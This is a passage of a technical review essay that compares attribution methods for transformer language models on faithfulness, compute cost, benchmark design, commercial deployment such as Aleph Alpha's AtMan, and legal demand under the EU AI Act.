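The researchers' claim that the softmax rule is a source of error assumes that leave-one-out is right. On SST, dropping the softmax rule everywhere more than doubled agreement with leave-one-out but slightly lowered the deletion score. A developer who tuned an efficient method to match leave-one-out would therefore have made it slightly worse at predicting the effect of removing several words. The result comes from one small model from 2018, so we can't infer how often this happens with current models.

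### Methods that take the same compute

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods that each need about two passes. Because these methods take about the same compute, large differences in their faithfulness would have to come from something else. In the test, a model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and has to choose between "are" and "is". Each method explains the difference between the two logits, and a good explanation should point to the verb's subject, "keys". A parser found the subject in 29,000 natural sentences, and the researchers scored only those where the model chose the right verb.

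The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. ALTI-Logit divides the logit among the layers' outputs and traces the attention part back to the input. LRP here uses CP-LRP's attention rule.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
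| Input-times-gradient | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

On Llama, the results range from barely above chance to 0.89 for the same number of passes. The best method also changes with the model. ALTI-Logit leads on GPT-2 but falls well behind AttnLRP on Llama, while the plain gradient ties for first place on BERT but is nearly useless on Llama. Arras and colleagues can't explain these differences, since the models are built from much the same parts. They say scores are likely lower on BERT because its tokenizer splits sentences into more pieces, which leaves more wrong tokens to choose from.

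Some of the researchers behind the comparison had also developed AttnLRP, so ALTI-Logit's win on GPT-2 makes the comparison more credible. However, the test assumes that the model uses the grammatical subject to choose the verb form. A model could choose the right form using another plural noun nearby, and a method that faithfully identified that noun would be marked wrong.

Small choices in scoring changed the results a lot. An earlier study had marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. With the right subjects, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a measure based on the subject's rank. Another measure tested whether the subject had a positive score and all other tokens had zero or negative scores. Nearly every method did worse than random numbers on this measure, because useful methods give small positive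 scores to many other words.

### What a deletion test rewards

Deletion tests don't need marked evidence, but their half-masked prompts make the results ambiguous. In the test that Liang and colleagues used for DeltaTrace, the answer's probability may drop halfway through because the model has lost the evidence or because the string of end-of-sequence tokens has disrupted its predictions. The test counts both as a success for the ranking.

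The benchmark makes this worse by replacing each value on a curve with the lowest one so far. Suppose the answer's score goes from 1 to 0.3 after the first of four steps, recovers to 0.7 and 0.5 at the next two, and ends at 0. The recovery suggests that the first drop came mostly from confusing the model, since it can still find the answer with even less text. The benchmark records 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, which improves the score by lowering the area under the curve from 0.50 to 0.35.

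Results also depend on how a test removes a token. Achtibat and colleagues set its embedding to zero, Liang and colleagues insert an end-of-sequence token in its place, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* hides it with the attention mask, but acknowledges that this may also take the model outside its normal range. A method that removes tokens the same way as the test has an advantage. If an end-of-sequence token in a certain position happens to disrupt the model's output, DeltaTrace gives the original token there a high score. The deletion test then confirms that score because it inserts the same end-of-sequence token, so both would be measuring the effect of the inserted token.

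Masking tokens the same way as the test gives only a limited advantage. On BERT, leave-one-out did exactly this and still did worse than both versions of LRP. Shared masking probably helps most when a method also shares the test's end point, the fully masked prompt, as DeltaTrace does. Scores for single removals match the test exactly at its first step, but less closely as more tokens are removed.

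One alternative is to retrain the model at each stage of deletion so that it adapts to incomplete text. Pramanik and colleagues report that the methods ranked in the same order under such tests as under their other measures, but they give no figures. Retraining a large model twenty times would take far more compute than any attribution method, and the results would apply to the retrained models instead of the original.

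### One method, 21 percent and 83 percent

The FlashTrace and DeltaTrace papers both tested AttnLRP on the same examples of a task in which Qwen3-8B has to follow a value through two steps of variable assignments. Both reported the share of relevant tokens that each method found.

| Method | Pan and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 21% | 83% |
| Information Flow Routes | 14% | 81% |
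| FlashTrace | 70% | 72% |
| Context length probing | 13% | 29% |
| Leave-one-out, by sentence | 6% | 27% |

In the first column, FlashTrace finds more than three times as much evidence as AttnLRP. In the second, AttnLRP beats FlashTrace.

Different versions of AttnLRP are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. AttnLRP's recovery rates on the tasks that involve retrieving planted numbers and its deletion scores on variable tracking both match across the two papers to within rounding. The papers must have measured recovery on variable tracking differently.

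With two steps, the budget doesn't explain the difference between the papers' results, because both count the top 10 percent of tokens. With ten steps, Liang and colleagues allow 30 percent, which must account for part of AttnLRP's rise from 17 to 77 percent there. The target doesn't seem to be the cause either. Liang and colleagues explain the answer tokens on this task, and Pan and colleagues did the same for the older methods, averaging the scores over the answer.

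The remaining possible explanation is that the two papers ranked different sets of tokens. Pan and colleagues ranked every token of the prompt, including the instructions and the question, while Liang and colleagues ranked only the passage that contains the assignments. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, with 100 in the question and 40 in the relevant assignments, and a method scores the question highest and the relevant assignments next. The top 10% of all tokens is then the 100 question tokens, so the recovery rate is zero. If only the 900 passage tokens are ranked, the top 10% is 90 tokens and includes all 40 relevant ones, even though the method and its scores are the same. Neither paper tests this explanation, but anyone with the saved scores could do so without running the model again.

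Ranking the whole prompt is arguably a worse protocol than ranking only the passage. The model can't answer without the question, so a faithful method should give the question a high score, but doing so lowers the method's result on Pan and colleagues' measure. FlashTrace's large lead may come mostly from the low scores it gives the question. When only the passage is ranked, AttnLRP finds more of the evidence than FlashTrace on three of the four variable-tracking tasks. On average, AttnLRP finds 79 percent, FlashTrace 77 percent and DeltaTrace 88 percent.

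Another mismatch affects the deletion scores in these papers. Pan and colleagues had the older methods explain only the answer, but the deletion test rescored the reasoning and the answer together. A token that shaped the reasoning but had no direct effect on the answer would therefore count in the test, even though the older methods were not applied to the reasoning. FlashTrace traces the answer back through the reasoning, so it comes closer to what the test measures. This may partly explain why AttnLRP's RISE score on the two-step task was 0.32, against FlashTrace's 0.13. Rerunning AttnLRP on the full response would show how much of the gap comes from this mismatch.

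The 6 percent recovery rate in the leave-one-out row also calls for caution, because it reflects the experimental setup more than removal methods in general. To save time, Pan and colleagues removed whole sentences and gave every token in a sentence the same score. They also left the model's reasoning in place, so the model could copy the answer from it.

### Is a cheaper explanation a less faithful one?

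Within a single method, saving memory or compute usually reduces faithfulness, because the full version is the standard and a shortcut can only approach it. Some savings don't reduce faithfulness at all. Key-value caching reuses numbers that would be the same if recomputed. Arras and colleagues rewrote AttnLRP as a modified gradient and ran it 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original code, with the same rules.

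Across methods, compute is a poor guide to faithfulness. AttnLRP beat integrated gradients with a tenth or less of the passes, and both forms of LRP beat leave-one-out in deletion tests on BERT. When Arora and colleagues ranked the components inside a model, expected gradients did better than activation patching, which used far more compute. More passes give a more precise estimate of whatever the method measures. For example, 300 steps of integrated gradients estimate the integral very precisely, but the choice of baseline is as arbitrary as it is with 20.

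Explaining a substitute model to save memory or compute can make the explanation less faithful to the target model. Chlenski and colleagues found that models that agree on an answer often disagree on removal scores. An operator who has the target model's weights is probably better off using a lightweight method on that model than a more demanding one on a substitute.

### An experiment that could settle it

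No comparison so far combines known causes, equal compute and a range of model sizes. An experiment with all three could resolve most of the remaining disputes.

The test would start with evidence whose effect is known, in prompts that read naturally. Suppose one sentence in the library prompt gives the late fee as ten cents and another gives it as fifty. The model's answer shows which sentence it used, without any masking, and the attribution should rank that sentence first. Swapping the two amounts would confirm that the model uses the sentence and isn't just biased toward one of the numbers. Other prompts would state the same fee twice, or split it over two sentences that are useless alone, because leave-one-out and Shapley values disagree in those cases. Evidence spread thinly over many words, as in a film review, is harder to plant. For that, researchers could train models to follow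 a known rule, or use synthetic tasks and models with known workings, both of which Arras and colleagues suggest.

Every method would then get the same memory limit and the same compute, such as the equivalent of 3, 10 and 50 forward passes. AttnLRP would use three passes with checkpointing and could use any remaining compute to average over slightly altered inputs. Leave-one-out would have to work with only as many sources as the compute allowed. Liu and colleagues' AttriBoT tests held GPU time equal but used leave-one-out as the reference. The target span and the eligible tokens would have to be the same for every method, and results for the passage and the whole prompt would appear side by side.

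Finally, the experiment would repeat all this on three or four sizes of one model family. The loss from HETA's low-rank approximation stayed between 0.01 and 0.02 for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but those models came from four families, and the best method in Arras and colleagues' test depended on the family.

Compute is not a major obstacle to comparing the methods. For the 70-billion-parameter example, running 1,000 prompts at 50 passes each takes 3.5×10¹⁹ operations per method, or a little over 30 hours on an A100 at its nominal peak. If the methods that need only three passes kept their lead over leave-one-out at the largest budget and model size, the supposed trade-off between compute and faithfulness would mostly disappear for anyone with access to the weights. If they fell behind as models grew, savings measured on small models would be a bad basis for choosing a method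 for large ones.

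## Whether cost is what keeps explanations out of use

A company that explains every answer it serves must pay for the extra computation each time, whereas researchers comparing attribution methods pay only once. Researchers who develop efficient methods often assume that this expense is why chatbots come without attributions. If so, methods that need less compute and memory should bring explanations into general use. They would change little if the obstacle is instead that closed models don't provide access to what the methods need, or that few people want the results.

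### The case for efficiency

Deiseroth and colleagues argued in 2023 that the memory needed for a backward pass makes explanations in production "uneconomical, if not impossible". Their argument is about hardware that many users share. If explaining an answer takes 50 times as much computation as producing it, a machine can produce 51 answers without explanations in the time it takes to produce one with an explanation, so a competitor that skips the explanations can charge far less.

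Reserving memory for backward passes also reduces the number of conversations a machine can hold. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model runs on four 80 GB cards. The weights take 140 of the 320 GB, which leaves 180 GB for the key-value caches of current conversations. In a Llama-style model of this size, where groups of attention heads share keys and values, a 5,000-token conversation needs about 1.6 GB of cache, so the machine can hold about 110 conversations. If the operator has to keep half the memory, 160 GB, free for backward passes, only 20 GB is left for caches, enough for 12 conversations.

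This argument was strong against a plain backward pass, but it is much weaker against newer implementations. With gradient checkpointing and fused attention, the backward pass in this example needs about 8 GB, and the machine can still hold 105 conversations. Explanations also take less computation than before. The fastest version of AttriBoT added about 3 percent to the GPU time of an answer. An operator with the model's weights no longer needs many times the resources of an answer to explain it.

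### Explanations on request

Aleph Alpha added AtMan to its language model Luminous in mid-April 2023 and let people try it for free in an online playground, according to Scientific American's *New Tool Reveals How AI Makes Decisions*.

In Aleph Alpha's interface, customers request an explanation in a separate call instead of receiving one with every answer. The call includes the prompt and the finished answer, and customers can mark it as low priority so that other users' requests go first. The default of around 30 scores takes about 30 extra runs of the model, so the AtMan paper's claim of explanations "at almost no extra cost" is true only for memory.

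Aleph Alpha kept working on the speed of its own serving software, the luminous worker. In October 2024, it made models run 2.5 to 6 times faster with attention manipulation switched on, with the largest gains when the server handled many requests at once. In the same month, the company introduced a second worker based on vLLM, a popular open-source server, so that customers could run many models from other developers. Aleph Alpha's *Announcing support for numerous additional open-source models through vLLM-based worker* (2024) lists text completion, streaming and splitting a model across GPUs as the supported features, but does not list explanations.

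Aleph Alpha's release notes from mid-2026, *PhariaAI v1.260600.0*, mark the luminous worker as deprecated, which usually means that a company plans to drop it, but don't mention the explanation service. The company's *SDK Reference* lists an explain function, but its presence in the client library doesn't guarantee that the server will keep supporting AtMan. Aleph Alpha's plans may change again, because it agreed in September 2026 to merge with Cohere, another developer of language models, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*.

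Aleph Alpha's experience is evidence that computation alone doesn't keep explanations out of a commercial product. It suggests that maintenance is also a burden. AtMan changes the attention step, so someone has to maintain that change in whatever software serves the model. A company that moves to a shared open-source server gets new models and faster code from other developers, but has to add AtMan itself. Aleph Alpha hasn't given this as its reason for dropping the luminous worker, and it hasn't published figures on how often customers asked for explanations.

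Other vendors also provide explanations only on request. Geodesia's *Explainability API* describes a product that evaluates model outputs but computes attributions only if the caller sets a flag. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its machine-learning platform, documents a separate explain call for models on the platform's endpoints, but the call may not work for Gemini, Google's own language model.

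Explaining answers only on request takes much less computation than explaining every answer. If users ask about one answer in 200, explanations that take 50 times the computation of an answer add 25 percent to the total. If they ask about one in 50, the total doubles. Memory is also less of a problem, at least for large operators. A company that runs a single copy of the model would need a second one for explanations, but a company with 100 copies could set aside one or two. More efficient methods are therefore necessary for explaining every answer, and for small operators, but a large operator could offer explanations on request without them.

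### Falling prices

The price of running models has dropped quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that price has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

The rate at which prices fall differs a lot from case to case. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a science exam on which OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent in January 2025 for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from 3-fold a year on one math benchmark to 25-fold on another.

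Suppose an answer costs one cent and an attribution method makes 50 calls that each cost the same. The table applies the 13-fold rate to a company that explains a million answers a day.

| | Price of one answer | Price of one explanation | Explanations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 cent | 50 cents | $500,000 |
| After one year | 0.08 cents | 3.8 cents | $38,500 |
| After two years | 0.006 cents | 0.3 cents | $2,960 |

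After about 18 months, 50 calls cost as much as a single call does now. But in every row, an explanation still costs 50 times as much as an answer. Whether that ratio matters depends on what limits the company's spending. A bank willing to pay a few cents to document a credit decision can afford the explanation after one year. A chatbot company that competes on price still spends 51 times as much per answer as a rival that explains nothing.

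The table's figures also apply only if the company keeps using models of today's quality. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because larger models offset the savings. If the company spends its savings on a better model, an answer still costs about a cent and the explanations still cost $500,000 a day. Falling prices help most with tasks that an older or smaller model already does well enough, such as sorting documents.

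For such tasks, the price may already be lower than the literature suggests. Rawal and colleagues classified film reviews with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, and described LIME and SHAP as infeasible even at that scale. At its 2025 release, the model cost 10 cents per million input tokens, so SHAP's default 500 calls on a 400-token review cost about two cents, and LIME's 5,000 calls about 20 cents. Explaining a thousand reviews with SHAP would cost about $20. Money is hardly the obstacle here, although the calls take time and can run into usage limits.

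### What closed models withhold

Rawal and colleagues have a second objection to LIME and SHAP, which lower prices wouldn't resolve. The model in their test returned only a decision, and most small changes to a review leave the decision the same. Gradient methods can't be used instead because they need the model's weights.

According to Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, GPT-5 and Claude return no token probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the few most likely tokens. These details date from the GPT-5 generation, and providers can change them with any release.

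In the library prompt, the model gives "Ten" a probability of 0.8 as the first word of its answer. Suppose the interface lists only the top few tokens, and "Ten" drops off the list when the user deletes the fee sentence. If the least likely token on the list has a probability of 0.01, the user knows only that the probability of "Ten" is now below 0.01, so the sentence's score is at least ln(0.8/0.01), or about 4.4. The ranking of sentences usually stays the same, though the user can't tell which of two very influential sentences matters more.

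Without any probabilities, the user misses weaker effects. Suppose deleting another sentence lowers the probability of "Ten" from 0.8 to 0.55. A model that always picks the most likely word still answers "Ten", so the sentence scores zero. The user could instead have the model sample words according to their probabilities and count how often it answers "Ten". About 50 runs of each version of the prompt are enough to tell 0.8 from 0.55 fairly reliably. A prompt with 50 sentences then takes 2,500 calls instead of 50, plus 50 for the original prompt.

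| What the user has | Scoring 50 sentences for a one-word answer |
|---|---|
| The weights | One forward and one backward pass with a gradient method or LRP |
| The probability of the answer | 50 calls with leave-one-out |
| Probabilities of the top few tokens | 50 calls, but only a minimum score for the strongest effects |
| Text only | 50 calls for a rough result, about 2,500 for a finer one |

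Restricted access is partly a cost problem, because a user can make up for some of the missing information with more calls. This works poorly for long answers, because the model rarely writes the same text twice. The user then has to compare the wording of different answers, as MExGen does, or use a smaller model, which may rely on different parts of the prompt than the original model does.

Rawal and colleagues show how explaining a substitute model can undermine an audit. The news organization The Markup had investigated whether Amazon's product rankings favor the company's own brands. Outsiders can't query that ranking system with altered products, so auditors commonly train a model to imitate such a system and explain the imitation. Rawal and colleagues built several imitations with almost the same accuracy, between 69 and 72 percent, but SHAP identified different features as important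 for different imitations. Amazon could therefore dispute any finding by pointing to another imitation that predicts its rankings about as well. More computing power would make the explanations more precise, but they would still describe an imitation rather than Amazon's system.

The provider could remove most of this barrier without publishing the model's weights. It could run a backward pass on its own servers and return only the scores, much as Aleph Alpha returned AtMan scores. It could also return the probability of an answer that the user supplies, which would make leave-one-out and ContextCite possible. Either option would reveal more about the model than text alone, and outsiders can use a model's probabilities to train an imitation of it. A provider may therefore refuse even if the explanation needs very little computation.

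### Whether attributions help people

Users who get explanations for free still need to know how to use them. Aleph Alpha recommends, for example, checking whether an answer comes from the documents in the prompt or from the model's training. In the examples in its *Explainability*, the context contributes nothing to an answer based on the model's general knowledge, and the company treats this as a sign that the answer is made up.

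The check can fail in both directions. If the library prompt states the fee twice, a well-supported answer can look invented under the service's default settings. A low score is a reason to look at the source text, as Patrick Schramowski, one of AtMan's developers, advised in Scientific American. An answer can also score high and be wrong, because the fee sentence may strongly influence an answer that misstates the fee.

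Different methods also give different explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. An auditor who runs two methods may therefore get two different rankings and have no way to choose between them. To address this, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting assumptions such as the baseline, which would help a researcher more than a loan applicant.

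Experiments with people give further reason for doubt. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had participants judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve their decisions compared with showing only the system's confidence. The AI systems were much weaker than today's models, so the result may not hold for current ones. But the user surveys for MExGen and FeatureSHAP don't contradict it, because they measured people's opinions of the explanations, not their decisions.

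Developers have a clearer use for attributions. In 2020, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organizations and found that most explanations in use went to engineers debugging a model, not to the people its decisions affected. The better-documented benefits for language models are also for developers. ContextCite found hidden instructions in a prompt, and AT2 picked out irrelevant passages whose removal improved the answers. An engineer can check such results by rerunning the model, but a customer reading a highlighted paragraph usually can't.

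Users can also ask a chatbot to explain its answer instead of relying on attributions. The explanation it writes may leave out what influenced the answer, but it is in plain language and takes only one more message. A company that sees its users are satisfied with these explanations has little reason to build anything else, even at low cost.

### What the law asks for

Legal duties could create demand for explanations even where users show little interest. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organization bases on a high-risk AI system and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a refused loan. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

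Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 covers only those systems, so a delay would affect when people can rely on it in practice.

The article doesn't require token scores, and a heat map over a loan application probably wouldn't be a clear explanation by itself. Computation is a minor expense because the organization owes an explanation only to people who ask. At GPT-4o's 2025 price, 1,000 LIME queries on a 5,000-token file cost $12.50, likely less than the staff time needed to answer a complaint. Access is the harder problem because the duty falls on the organization that uses the system, and a bank that rents a closed model can't compute gradients or, in many cases, see token probabilities.

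Regulators face a similar limit. Rawal and colleagues point out that Article 74 of the Act gives authorities access to test data and model outputs, but doesn't always let them inspect the whole model or try the new inputs that LIME and SHAP require. They present Rule of Thumb's ability to work within this limit as an advantage, though a regulator couldn't tell from its scores whether changing a feature would change a decision.

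Drug regulators come closer to asking for attributions by name. According to Rawal and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency recommends measures such as SHAP and LIME for reviewing and monitoring black-box models. Joint guidance from the agency and the US Food and Drug Administration lists explainability as good practice without requiring a particular method. A drug developer can choose an open model and spend hours of computing time on one analysis, so cost and access are smaller obstacles than they are for a public chatbot.

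### Separating cost from access and usefulness

Each possible obstacle predicts something different about who would use explanations, and when.

| What to observe | If cost is the obstacle | If access is the obstacle | If usefulness is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of open models get methods that add a few percent to computation | They start explaining every answer | They already explain answers | Little changes |
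| A closed provider starts returning answer probabilities | Little changes until calls become cheaper | Other companies start selling attributions | Little changes |
| A chatbot offers instant, free attributions to randomly chosen users | Many keep using them | Many keep using them | Few return after trying them |

The situation in the first row has already begun. AttnLRP and AttriBoT have been public since 2024, and anyone who serves an open model can use them, subject to the license restrictions on LRP. If attributions remain rare in those services, neither computation nor access is a good explanation, though upkeep could be. Anyone surveying these operators would need to ask whether they had tried an efficient method and, if they stopped, why, because operators that have never tried one may name cost only because it seems the obvious reason.

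Aleph Alpha may already have evidence on the third row. It had the weights and a working method, and it offered free trials for a time. It could check its records for what share of customers requested explanations, whether they came back, and whether requests rose after explanations became several times faster in October 2024. A rise among existing customers would suggest that waiting time or expense had held them back. If requests stayed flat, waiting time and expense were probably not the main reasons people didn't use explanations.

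Usage alone can't show whether explanations improve decisions, since people may like an explanation that misleads them. Testing this requires an experiment on models with known faults. Researchers could train résumé filters, some of which penalize older applicants, and ask auditors to find the faulty ones. One group would get only the filters' decisions. A second would also get written self-explanations, a third would get attributions from a three-pass method, and a fourth would get attributions from thousands of model calls. If the last two groups found equally many faulty filters, the extra computation wouldn't have helped the audit. If neither did better than the group with only the decisions, reducing the computation needed for attributions wouldn't help these auditors.
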